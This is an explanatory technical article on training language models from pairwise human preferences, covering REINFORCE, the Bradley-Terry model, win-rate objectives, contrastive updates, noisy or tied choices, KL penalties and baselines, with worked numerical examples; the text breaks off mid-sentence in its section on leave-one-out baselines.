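# Training a model from choices between two of its outputs

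## What is being learned, and from what signal

Preference training changes a language model using people's judgements about its outputs, most commonly a choice between two of them. Suppose a user asks a chat assistant to summarise a newspaper article. The assistant shows two summaries and asks which is better, and the user clicks the second. That click gives the developer one bit of information, which is that the user chose the second summary over the first. The developer cannot tell from it why the user chose that summary, or whether it was good or merely less bad than the other. The developer has to work out from many thousands of these choices how to adjust billions of numbers inside the model so that its later summaries are more like the ones people pick.

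ChatGPT has collected choices between two of its answers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates how noisy this data can be with a screen from an early version of ChatGPT, in which the two answers hardly differ in content. Lambert also points out that a model can still learn from a choice when both outputs are wrong or both are right.

### The policy and its gradient

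What training changes is the policy. This is the model seen as a probability distribution: for a prompt x (here the article plus the request) it gives every possible output y a probability π(y|x). Nobody could write down that distribution as a list, because the number of possible summaries is astronomical, but a language model doesn't need the list. It produces one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole output is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as in the tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*. For an output y made of tokens t₁ to tₘ,

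π(y|x) = π(t₁|x) · π(t₂|x, t₁) · … · π(tₘ|x, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9 has probability 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.09. The product becomes very small for longer outputs. A hundred-token summary whose tokens each had probability 0.5 would be generated about once in 10³⁰ tries. Practitioners therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The three-token output has a log-probability of −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41.

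The model's parameters, written θ, are the adjustable numbers that determine all these probabilities. The central object in everything that follows is the log-probability gradient,

s(y) = ∇ log π(y|x)

where ∇ means the derivative with respect to each parameter in turn. So s(y) is a long list with one entry per parameter, and each entry measures how fast the log-probability of y rises as that parameter rises. Taken together the entries form a direction in parameter space, the one that most increases log π(y|x). A small step along s(y) makes y more likely and a small step against it makes y less likely. And since the log-probability is a sum over tokens, s(y) is a sum over tokens too. If a developer multiplies s(y) by a single verdict on a whole summary, that verdict falls equally on every token in it, including those in the one sentence that was wrong.

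The basic way of using s(y) is a policy gradient algorithm called REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The model samples an output, someone judges it with a number R(y), and the training program adds to the parameters a small multiple of that number times s(y):

θ ← θ + α · R(y) · s(y)

Here α is the step size. REINFORCE is an acronym for the formula, as Lambert explains. The "nonnegative factor" is α, the "characteristic eligibility" is s(y), and the "offset reinforcement" is the judgement minus a baseline, an optional quantity used to reduce noise. The update makes the sampled output more likely, in proportion to how good it was.

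That sounds plausible enough, but it isn't obvious that it improves the average judgement, since the policy also raises mediocre outputs whenever it happens to sample them. Williams showed that the updates do lie, on average, along the gradient of expected reward. The argument takes four lines. The average judgement is

J = Σ π(y|x) R(y)

with the sum running over all outputs. If the judgements themselves do not depend on θ, its gradient is

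∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y|x)

The derivative of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π, so ∇π(y|x) = π(y|x) s(y), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(y|x) R(y) s(y)

The right-hand side is the average of R(y) s(y) over outputs sampled from the policy. A developer can estimate that average from a handful of samples, without summing over all possible summaries. The estimate doesn't require differentiating R, so R(y) can come from a person, whose judgement has no known formula.

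Suppose a policy has only two possible outputs, A and B, and a single parameter θ, with π(A) = σ(θ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. If π(A) = 0.8, differentiating the log probabilities gives s(A) = 0.2 and s(B) = −0.8. A judge gives A four stars and B five. When the policy samples A, the update (leaving out α) is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, which makes A more likely even though it is the worse output. When the policy samples B, which happens one time in five, the update is 5 × (−0.8) = −4, which makes B more likely. The average update is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−4) = −0.16, so REINFORCE favours B on average, even though four updates out of five favour A.

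One fact about s(y) recurs through the whole subject: under the policy's own sampling, its average is zero.

Σ π(y|x) s(y) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

The probabilities always add up to one, so no change of parameters can raise all of them, and the pushes cancel on average. In the toy policy, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−0.8) = 0. Adding a constant to every judgement therefore doesn't change the average update. If the judge had given 104 and 105 stars, the two possible updates would have been 20.8 and −84, and their average, weighted by probability, would still be −0.16. Only differences between judgements affect the average update. The part they share adds noise, and baselines are used to remove it.

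The cancellation depends on how the outputs are sampled. If A and B appear equally often, for example because another model wrote them, the average of s(y) in the same example is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.8) = −0.3. Adding a constant to the judgements then pushes the policy towards B, even though the constant favours neither output.

For most neural networks, s(y) is too large and complex to inspect, but some models are simple enough that it can be written out. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) uses a model that describes each candidate translation by a list of features and makes its probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of them. In this model, s(y) is the features of the sampled translation minus the average features under the policy, so it averages to zero. The feedback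 is a loss between 0 and 1, with 0 for a perfect translation, and the algorithm steps against s(y) in proportion to the loss. A perfect translation therefore causes no update. If the algorithm instead stepped along s(y) in proportion to a reward, defined as one minus the loss, a perfect translation would get the full weight of 1, and a translation with a loss of 1 would cause no update. The two versions differ at every step by exactly s(y), so their average updates are the same.

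### Ratings, choices and the Bradley-Terry model

A rating is an absolute judgement of one output, so it supplies the number R(y) directly. Lambert's examples are a scale from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent) and the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply. In a choice, a person picks the better of two outputs to the same prompt. The winner is called the chosen output, y_w, and the loser is called the rejected output, y_l. Each is called the other's rival.

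In practice, ratings and choices overlap. Some early projects asked people to mark how strongly they preferred one answer on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that they then reduced the mark to a binary signal for training. Other developers collect ratings and construct choices from them by pairing the highest-rated output with a random lower-rated one. For training, the important difference is that a choice gives neither output a score. People may choose a summary over a careless one but reject it in favor of a careful one. An output's win rate, the probability that people choose it over another output, therefore means little unless the other output is specified.

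To get from win rates to one number per output takes an assumption, and nearly everyone makes the same one. The Bradley-Terry model supposes that each output has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of a person choosing y over y′ is

P(y over y′) = e^r(y) / (e^r(y) + e^r(y′)) = σ(r(y) − r(y′))

If two outputs have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. With a reward gap of 1, the higher-reward output has a chance of 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. This rises to 88% with a gap of 2 and 95% with a gap of 3. Each unit multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other.

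The formula uses only the gap between the two rewards, so choices determine rewards only up to an added constant. Rewards of 1 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 101 and 100. Zeng and colleagues state that the best-fitting reward is unique only once somebody fixes its value for one reference output. Because both outputs in a choice answer the same prompt, the constant can even vary from prompt to prompt. However many choices we collect between summaries of one article, and between poems about another subject, they can't determine whether the best summary deserves a higher reward than the best poem. The constant doesn't affect a policy gradient on average, because it multiplies s(y), which averages to zero for each prompt.

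*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than a dozen derivations of the Bradley-Terry formula. One of the simplest requires odds to multiply along a chain. If people choose A over B at 3 to 1, and B over C at 2 to 1, they should choose A over C at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time. That requirement, with a strength for each item, is enough to produce the formula. A different derivation, which Zeng and colleagues use, assumes that a person perceives each output's reward plus a random error and picks the output with the larger total. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the result is exactly the Bradley-Terry formula. Normally distributed errors give a slightly different curve, but Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fitted models are usually very similar.

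The exact curve therefore matters less than the assumption that a single number per output accounts for everybody's choices. That assumption rules out a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Under the formula, a large enough gap between two outputs' numbers also makes the choice practically certain, but people sometimes click the wrong button even when the answer is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random, which caps the predicted chance of either choice at 95%.

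### From judgement to update

A developer can use human judgements to change θ in three main ways. The first is to use the choice itself as the weight, stepping along s(y_w) and against s(y_l). The second, for a developer who has ratings, is to use the rating as R(y) in REINFORCE. The third is to first fit a reward model, a network that learns to predict people's judgements, and then use its scores as the weights.

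The methods behind this kind of training are much older than language models. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two handwriting specimens on different occasions does not always give the same answer. He assumed normally distributed errors and used the proportion of "better" verdicts to place specimens on a scale whose origin he called arbitrary. Ernst Zermelo published what is now the Bradley-Terry formula in 1928, for chess, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Bradley's *Paired Comparisons* names food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable fields of application. In the mid-2010s, machine translation adopted learning from verdicts on a system's own samples, called bandit learning after the gambler who finds out only what the slot machine he played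 pays out. Sokolov and colleagues simulated the user with BLEU, a measure of similarity to a human translation that they hid from the learner. A system trained on other kinds of text scored 0.258 on news commentary, their single-verdict method raised this to 0.271, and a system with full access to in-domain translations reached 0.285. A competing method that compared two settings of the parameters at every step scored 0.273 but needed two judgements per step. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues combined choices, the Bradley-Terry formula and policy gradients at scale. People compared one- to two-second clips of Atari games and simulated robots, a reward model learned from their choices, and a policy gradient algorithm trained the agent on the predicted rewards. Christiano and colleagues used a reward model because the agents needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience and people could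 judge less than 1% of it. Lambert dates the first work of this kind on language models to 2019. Summarisation was among the early tasks, and OpenAI later trained ChatGPT with the same family of methods.

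## Turning one choice into one update

REINFORCE can use a choice directly. Let o be 1 if a person picks the output y over a rival y′, and 0 if the person picks y′. Training with o in place of R(y) maximises the average of o, which is the chance that people choose the policy's output over the rival.

### The win rate as an objective

Fix a prompt x, and write P(y over y′) for the chance that a randomly selected person chooses y over y′. Suppose the rivals come from some distribution μ. The win rate of a single output is its average chance of beating such a rival,

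W(y) = Σ μ(y′) P(y over y′)

with the sum running over all rivals y′. The win rate of the policy is the average of W over the policy's own outputs,

J(θ) = Σ π(y) W(y)

and the full objective averages J over prompts as well. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, define the win rate between two policies in the same way.

The rivals can come from an earlier version of the model, from a competitor's model or from human writers. As long as μ does not change when θ changes, W(y) is a fixed number for each output, and it can play the part of R(y) in Williams's derivation. That gives ∇J as the average of W(y) s(y) over the policy's outputs. Nobody knows W(y), but for a given y the average of o over rivals and people is exactly W(y), so a single click can stand in for it:

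∇J = average of o · s(y)

As with ratings, subtracting a constant from o leaves the average update unchanged. Subtracting ½ gives

∇J = average of (o − ½) s(y)

The update now moves the parameters half a unit along s(y) after a win and half a unit in the opposite direction after a loss. Munos and colleagues subtract the same ½ to reduce variance.

These steps don't use the Bradley-Terry model, so P can be any table of probabilities, including one that no set of hidden rewards could produce.

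Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that the win rate is the only evaluation of a model that choice data can support by itself. They impose two conditions on a score. First, when the prompt, the output and the rival are each a single fixed text, the score must rise with the probability that people choose the output. Second, scores must average, so a model that behaves like model A half the time and like model B the other half must score the mean of A's and B's scores, and the same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and of rivals. They prove that the only scores satisfying both conditions are the win rate and close variants that apply an increasing function to each probability before averaging. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, average reward is one of these variants, with the logarithm of the odds as the function. The proof depends mainly on the averaging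 condition, which a developer could reasonably reject. Someone who cares most about the prompts on which a model does worst, for example, does not want good performance elsewhere to make up for them.

The win rate also doesn't reflect how much an output wins by. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) gives an example with two options, where one always earns 0 and the other earns 1 nine times in ten and −20 otherwise, for an average of −1.1. The second option wins 90% of comparisons, so training on choices moves the model towards it, while training on average reward would move the model away from it.

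### Why the rival stays frozen

In the ChatGPT example, both answers came from the same assistant. The rival distribution μ is then the policy itself, and this creates a problem. The policy's win rate against itself is

Σ π(y) π(y′) P(y over y′) = ½

with the sum running over all pairs. The two chances P(y over y′) and P(y′ over y) add up to 1, so every win for one copy of the policy is a loss for the other. An excellent policy and a terrible one both score exactly ½. The win rate stays at ½ whatever the parameters are, so its derivative is zero and there is nothing to climb.

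The product rule of calculus shows where the signal went. The policy appears twice in the sum, so the derivative has two parts:

Σ W(y) ∇π(y) + Σ (1 − W(y)) ∇π(y)

The first part raises the probability of outputs that tend to win. The second raises the probability of outputs that tend to lose, because a policy also wins more often when its rival gets worse. The two parts sum to Σ ∇π(y), which is zero.

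The developer can fix this by keeping the first part and dropping the second. The developer treats the rival as a frozen copy of the policy, computes the gradient of the win rate against that copy, takes a step, and then replaces the copy with the updated policy. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) express the freezing as a stop-gradient, an instruction that makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. Yu proves that, on average, updates from choices between a policy's own samples follow exactly this gradient.

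A program that uses (o − ½) s(y) treats the rival as fixed, because it never differentiates the rival's probability. Differentiating both probabilities would instead give o · (s(y) + s(y′)), which raises the loser's probability along with the winner's and averages to zero.

Another way around the problem is to draw the rival from a distribution that differs from the policy. Kreutzer, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning*, trained a translation model on simulated choices and differentiated through both translations. To produce the second translation, they picked a random position and reversed the model's ranking of the next word there. The two translations therefore followed different distributions, so the average result was no longer constant.

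Refreshing the frozen copy after every step resets the win rate against it to ½, so that win rate can't show whether training is working. Developers need a second, fixed opponent for that. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) used the model they had started from, and compared the trained model with it on 1,000 prompts that they kept out of training.

In a summarisation experiment by Munos and colleagues, training a policy against the fixed initial model was a worse way to beat that model than training the policy against its own current copy. A model of human preferences stood in for people during training, and a larger language model, PaLM 2, compared the results. The policy trained against the initial model beat it 94.3% of the time. The policy trained against its own current copy beat the initial model 98.3% of the time, and beat the first policy 78.9%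 of the time. The strongest results came from rivals that blended the current policy with a small share of the initial model. A policy trained against one such blend won 59.2% of comparisons with the policy trained purely against itself. Munos and colleagues did not tune each method separately, so these gaps are only a rough guide. The fixed opponent may have been less useful because a weak opponent soon loses to almost everything. Once o is nearly always 1, the clicks hardly distinguish a good summary from a better one.

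### Using both outputs

The update (o − ½) s(y) trains the policy on one output, y, and uses the other only for comparison. When both outputs come from the current policy, the developer can train on both.

Draw y₁ and y₂ independently from π, and let o be 1 if the person picks y₁. Seen from y₁, the estimate of the gradient is (o − ½) s(y₁). Seen from y₂, the rival is y₁ and the result is 1 − o, so the estimate is (½ − o) s(y₂). The mean of the two is

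½ (o − ½) (s(y₁) − s(y₂))

If the person picks y₁, then o − ½ is ½ and the expression becomes ¼ (s(y₁) − s(y₂)). If the person picks y₂, the sign flips and it becomes ¼ (s(y₂) − s(y₁)). In both cases the update is

¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l))

One choice therefore moves the parameters a quarter of a unit along the gradient of the chosen output's log-probability and a quarter of a unit against the gradient of the rejected output's log-probability.

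This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average is exactly ∇J, because it is the mean of two terms that each average to ∇J. For a given y₁, the other output is an independent draw from the policy, so the average of o is W(y₁), the chance that people choose y₁ over such a draw. The first term, (o − ½) s(y₁), therefore has the same average as (W(y₁) − ½) s(y₁), which is ∇J. For a given y₂, the average of 1 − o is W(y₂) for the same reason, so the second term, (½ − o) s(y₂), also averages to ∇J.

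The proof assumes that the two draws are independent and come from the current policy. It would fail, for example, if the developer showed the model its first answer and asked for a different one, because the second answer would then depend on the first. The proof also assumes that the two chances for each pair add up to 1.

Calandriello and colleagues call updates of this kind contrastive, because the gradient flows through both outputs, and give conditions under which they are less noisy than one-sided updates. The same swap works with numerical rewards. In *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) exchange the two outputs, average, and get ½ (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) (s(y₁) − s(y₂)). The choice-based update has o − ½ in place of the difference in reward, so its size doesn't depend on whether the chosen output was slightly better or much better, whereas theirs grows with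 that difference.

Because s(y) is a sum over tokens, the terms for any opening the two summaries share cancel in the difference. If the summaries start with the same ten tokens and then differ, the terms for those ten tokens are identical in s(y_w) and s(y_l), so the update comes only from the terms for the eleventh token onward.

The method extends to more than two outputs. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) sample several outputs from the policy, compare every pair, and use each output's share of wins as its reward. With four outputs this takes six comparisons, and each output is compared with three others instead of one. Yu proves that the share of wins is an unbiased estimate of the win rate for a group of any size. The quarter-unit update above is the two-output case.

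### An example with three outputs

Suppose a policy can produce only three summaries, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. People choose A over B 40% of the time, A over C 70% of the time, and B over C 80% of the time. An output that meets an identical copy of itself wins half the time. The win rates against the policy are then

W(A) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.51

W(B) = 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.61

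W(C) = 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.31

Weighted by how often the policy produces each summary, they average to 0.5, as they must.

Let the parameters be three logits, one per summary. A logit is an unnormalised score, and the policy makes each summary's probability proportional to the exponential of its logit. Then s(y) has the entry 1 − π(y) for the logit of y, and each other entry is minus the probability of the corresponding summary. So s(A) is (0.5, −0.3, −0.2) and s(B) is (−0.5, 0.7, −0.2). Averaging (W(y) − ½) s(y) over the policy's outputs gives a gradient of π(y) (W(y) − ½) for the logit of y, which Yu also derives. The gradient is 0.5 × 0.01 = +0.005 for A, 0.3 × 0.11 = +0.033 for B, and 0.2 × (−0.19) = −0.038 for C.

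Now suppose the policy happens to produce A and B, and the person clicks on B. The update is

¼ (s(B) − s(A)) = ¼ (−1, +1, 0) = (−0.25, +0.25, 0)

This looks very different from the average. It lowers A, which the average gradient slightly raises. It leaves the logit of C alone, although C has the largest gradient of the three. And it moves B more than seven times as far as the average does. The average emerges only when all the possible pairs and clicks come together:

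| Pair | How often it comes up | Usual result | Average change to A | Average change to B | Average change to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30% | B wins 60% | −0.015 | +0.015 | 0 |
| A and C | 20% | A wins 70% | +0.020 | 0 | −0.020 |
| B and C | 12% | B wins 80% | 0 | +0.018 | −0.018 |
| The same summary twice | 38% | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 100% | | +0.005 | +0.033 | −0.038 |

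With a step size of 1, the click for B over A would change the probabilities from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 40%, 39.5% and 20.5%. C becomes slightly more likely, even though it wasn't in the comparison, because each probability depends on all the logits. The new policy would win 50.8% of comparisons with the old one. But 40% of the people who see this pair click on A, and their click would produce a policy that wins only 49.5%. A step along the exact average gradient would produce one that wins 50.25%. Practitioners use small steps and batches of many choices so that the effects of individual clicks can average out.

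The factor π(y) in the gradient also makes rare outputs move slowly. Yu gives an example with six options in which two share the top reward but have probabilities of only 1.6% and 4%, while a mediocre option has 68%. The mediocre option beats the options below it often enough that its logit rises faster than those of the two best, and for a while it takes probability from them. In a random search over 200,000 combinations of rewards and policies, Yu found that the best options lost probability this way in 3.2% of cases. Yet when every option has a fixed reward, only a policy that has settled on the best options is stable. If a policy has settled on anything worse, even a small amount of probability on a better option will grow.

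A real language model uses the same parameters for all outputs rather than a separate logit for each summary. Training on a click for B over A therefore also changes the probabilities of summaries that nobody has seen, particularly those that resemble A or B.

### Ties, mistakes and biased choices

Many interfaces let people declare a tie. If the developer records a tie as o = ½, then o − ½ is zero and the parameters do not change. The proof above still holds, with a tie counting as half a win for each output.

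Ties are common. In chatbot arenas, users compare two models' answers to the same question and vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) counts 18.7% of votes in its data as ties and another 17.0% as "both are bad". Under the rule above, more than a third of those votes would produce no update, even when the user judged both answers bad. The share may be higher when both answers come from one policy. In Chatbot Arena data, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds ties in 44% of votes between two versions of the same model and in 35% of votes between unrelated models.

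Discarding a tie and sampling new pairs for the same prompt until somebody makes a choice changes the objective. If 60% of a prompt's pairs end in ties, resampling makes its average update 2.5 times as large, because only the other 40% are counted. Prompts with many ties therefore gain weight relative to other prompts. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that ties are 35% to 37% more likely on the easiest and on the most objective queries, and have little to do with how close the two models are in rating. Resampling would thus shift training towards easy factual questions. Recording ties as zeros avoids this.

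People also misclick. Suppose that each recorded choice is wrong with probability e, whatever the outputs are. The recorded value of o − ½ then has the right sign with probability 1 − e and the wrong sign with probability e, so its average is

(1 − e)(o − ½) − e(o − ½) = (1 − 2e)(o − ½)

If a fraction e of the clicks are errors, the average update is multiplied by 1 − 2e and keeps its direction. With 10% errors, the gradient in the three-summary example becomes (+0.004, +0.026, −0.030). With 25% errors, it is half its error-free size, and at 50% the clicks carry no information. The developer decides what counts as an error, but this calculation concerns clicks that don't match what the person meant. The 40% of people who choose A over B may like A better, in which case their clicks belong in the win rate.

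Errors shrink the average update but not the randomness of individual clicks, so doubling the step size doesn't restore the ratio of signal to noise. With 25% errors, restoring it takes about four times as many choices. Yu tested this on a simulated spacecraft that learns to land, with a program making the comparisons. The final score averaged 262 with correct labels and 70 when Yu flipped a quarter of them at random, with large differences between runs. Errors of about the same overall frequency did little damage when they fell mainly on near ties (258) or favoured whichever flight came first (250). A version of the method that subtracts a learned prediction from each result scored 259 even with random flips, so the flipped labels still contained enough information to learn from.

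The average update keeps its direction only if the error rate is the same everywhere. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), a study of right-or-wrong rewards that noise sometimes flips, lets the rate vary by prompt and proves that training still improves the policy, though less efficiently. But with choices, an error rate of 5% on easy prompts and 40% on hard ones would multiply their average updates by 0.9 and 0.2. Easy prompts would then have four and a half times as much influence relative to hard ones as they had before. Rates can also differ between pairs. Suppose people confuse only A and B, and get that pair wrong 40% of the time. The gradient in the example changes from (+0.005, +0.033, −0.038) to (+0.017, +0.021, −0.038), so B still rises fastest, but only slightly faster than A. This fits Yu's result that with errors near ties, the best option remains stable even though training increases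 a slightly different win rate from the original.

Position bias is easier to deal with. Suppose B would beat A 60% of the time without the bias, and people are 10 percentage points more likely to pick a summary when it appears first and 10 points less likely when it appears second. B then wins 70% of the time when shown first and 50% when shown second. If the interface randomises the order, the average is still 60%, so the bias adds noise but doesn't change the average update. Two independent draws from one policy are already in random order, so showing them in the order they were generated works too. The order becomes a problem when it depends on the content. For example, an interface that puts whichever answer finishes first at the top would usually put the shorter one there, and a position bias would turn into a preference for short answers.

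Randomising the order doesn't cancel a bias towards a property of the output itself, such as its length, because a long output is long in either position. Suppose C is much longer than A and B, and people who can't judge the content favour length, which raises C's chance against each of the others by 20 percentage points. C now wins 50% of comparisons with A and 40% with B. The gradient becomes (−0.015, +0.021, −0.006), so training makes A less likely and hardly changes the probability of C. If length raised C's chance by 30 points instead, the gradient on C would be +0.010, and training would make C, the worst summary, more likely. Collecting more choices doesn't help either, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong gradient more precise.

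### The procedure, with a penalty for drifting

Most developers add a penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training. The standard penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log π(y) − log π_ref(y) over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the policy equals the reference model and grows as the two move apart. In the update from one choice, the penalty changes only the weight:

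```
repeat:
    draw a prompt x
    draw y1 and y2 independently from the current policy
    show them to a person in random order
    o = 1 if the person picks y1, 0 if y2, 1/2 for a tie
    d = [log π(y1|x) − log π_ref(y1|x)]
        − [log π(y2|x) − log π_ref(y2|x)]
    w = 1/2 · (o − 1/2 − β·d)        (treat w as a constant)
    θ ← θ + α · w · (s(y1) − s(y2))
```

With β = 0 this is the quarter-unit update. Otherwise the update also depends on d, which measures how far training has favoured y1 over y2 compared with the reference model. Suppose β = 0.1 and the policy has doubled the probability of y1 and halved that of y2, so d is log 4, or about 1.39. Another click for y1 then gets a weight of 0.18 instead of 0.25, while a click for y2 gets −0.32 instead of −0.25. The penalty weakens clicks that would push the policy further the same way and strengthens those that would bring it back.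 At d = 5, a click for y1 has no effect, and beyond that it slightly lowers the probability of y1.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse an update with this weight and cap its size. They show that, apart from the cap and a constant factor, it matches a method that Calandriello and colleagues had derived from a squared loss designed for stored pairs. In that loss, the target for d is 1/(2β), or 5 when β is 0.1.

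If the rival stays frozen throughout training, the policy that maximises the win rate minus the penalty is proportional to π_ref(y) e^(W(y)/β). Without a penalty, the policy in the three-summary example would end up producing only B and win 61% of comparisons with the original. With β = 0.1 and the original policy as the reference model, it would settle at about 37% A, 61% B and 2% C, and win 57% of comparisons. With β = 1, it would barely change, ending at 50% A, 33% B and 16% C. If the developer refreshes the rival after each step, W changes along with the policy, so it is harder to predict where training ends up, especially if people's choices form cycles.

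Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a closely related update on a language model with nine billion parameters. They replaced the click with a probability p, predicted by a reward model fitted to simulated choices, so each output received the weight p − ½. They processed every pair in both orders, which produces the same difference s(y₁) − s(y₂), and penalised distance from a moving average of the policy's recent parameters. They found that adding a small positive constant to every weight kept performance from collapsing later in training. Such a constant should make no difference on average for independent samples from the policy, but many of their pairs consisted of the highest- and lowest-scoring of sixteen samples, where its effects need not cancel.

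## The rejected output as a baseline

The update from one choice, ¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l)), has a term for the chosen output and a term for the rejected one. When both outputs come from the current policy, the two terms are equal on average, so the policy doesn't learn what people like from one and what they dislike from the other. A developer could delete either term, double the other and get the same average update. Keeping both usually makes the update less noisy.

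### Dropping one of the terms

A click only sorts the two outputs into a winner and a loser. The sum s(y_w) + s(y_l) therefore equals s(y₁) + s(y₂), whichever output the person picks. Both outputs are draws from the policy, and s(y) averages to zero over such draws, so the sum averages to zero too. The average of s(y_w) must then be exactly the opposite of the average of s(y_l). Since ¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l)) averages to ∇J, each of these does as well:

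½ s(y_w)  and  −½ s(y_l)

The contrast between the two outputs is the mean of these one-sided updates. It is also the chosen-only update with a correction:

¼ (s(y_w) − s(y_l)) = ½ s(y_w) − ¼ (s(y_w) + s(y_l))

The correction averages to zero, so it affects only the noise. Statisticians call a term like this a control variate.

How much noise the correction removes depends on the choices. Suppose the two outputs are so close in quality that people are equally likely to choose either. Then s(y_w) and s(y_l) are independent draws with the same variance V, summed over all parameters. The chosen-only update has variance V/4, and the contrast has (V + V)/16, or V/8, so a developer using the contrast needs half as many choices for the same precision. In this case, ¼ is also the coefficient for the correction that leaves the least variance.

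The three-summary example shows where the extra noise comes from. The policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a person picks B over A:

| Update | Change to A | Change to B | Change to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen only, ½ s(B) | −0.25 | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| Rejected only, −½ s(A) | −0.25 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| Contrast | −0.25 | +0.25 | 0 |

The comparison did not include output C, but the chosen-only update still lowers C's probability, because raising the probability of B, the chosen output, lowers the probability of every other output. The rejected-only update raises C's probability, because lowering the probability of the rejected output raises the probability of the others. When the update uses both outputs, these two effects on C cancel.

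The chosen-only update also moves the policy when there is nothing to learn. If the policy produces A twice, the contrast is zero, but ½ s(A) still raises A's logit by 0.25. Over all pairs and clicks, the variance summed over the three logits is 0.148 for the chosen-only update, 0.157 for the rejected-only update and 0.075 for the contrast.

The contrast can be noisier than the chosen-only update. Suppose a one-parameter policy produces a good summary 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, and people always choose the good one. The chosen output is nearly always the good summary, so the chosen-only update is nearly always ½ × 0.1 = 0.05, close to the true gradient of 0.045. The contrast is 0.25 for the 18% of pairs that contain one summary of each sort and zero for the rest, so its variance is almost four times that of the chosen-only update.

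A person's choice affects only the sign of the contrast, so the contrast's average squared size is the same however people choose. The chosen-only update has a smaller average squared size only if the squared gradient of chosen outputs is, on average, less than half that of outputs in general. People often find it hard to choose between two outputs of the same model, so the case where either output is equally likely to be chosen is probably the better guide to practice.

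All of this holds only if the outputs come from the current policy. With pairs from another source, s(y₁) + s(y₂) may not average to zero, and deleting the rejected term changes what the policy learns.

### Baselines for numerical rewards

Developers who train on numerical rewards reduce noise by subtracting a baseline from each reward. The baseline can be any value that doesn't depend on the output being rewarded.

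The baseline that takes the least compute is a running mean of all the rewards so far. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) uses one in its simplest method, and machine translation researchers used one earlier. But every prompt gets the same baseline, so nearly every output looks good on an easy prompt.

A more resource-intensive option is a value function, a second network that learns to predict the policy's average reward on each prompt. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training language models on a reward model's scores, uses one. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO can require four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function.

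A method called ReMax avoids the extra network. It generates one more output greedily, by taking the most probable token at every step, and uses that output's reward as the baseline.

The earlier star-rating example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and a judge gives A four stars and B five. The average update is −0.16 in every row. For the running mean, we assume that outputs to other prompts average three stars.

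| Baseline | Value | Update after A | Update after B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.80 | −4.00 | 3.69 |
| Running mean | 3 | +0.20 | −1.60 | 0.52 |
| Greedy output (A) | 4 | 0 | −0.80 | 0.10 |
| Exact average reward | 4.2 | −0.04 | −0.64 | 0.06 |

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Ye and colleagues, 2026) treats the exact average reward as the ideal baseline. It gives the update the lowest variance of any baseline that depends only on the prompt, if the squared size of s(y) is uncorrelated with the reward. In the example the two are correlated, because the rarer output has both the larger gradient and the better rating. A baseline of 4.8 would be better than the average there, because the update would be −0.16 every time.

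### The other sample as the baseline

In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, the developer samples several outputs to each prompt and uses the average reward of the others as the baseline for each one. The outputs are independent, so the average update is still correct. With two outputs, each one's baseline is simply the other's reward, and the mean of the two updates is

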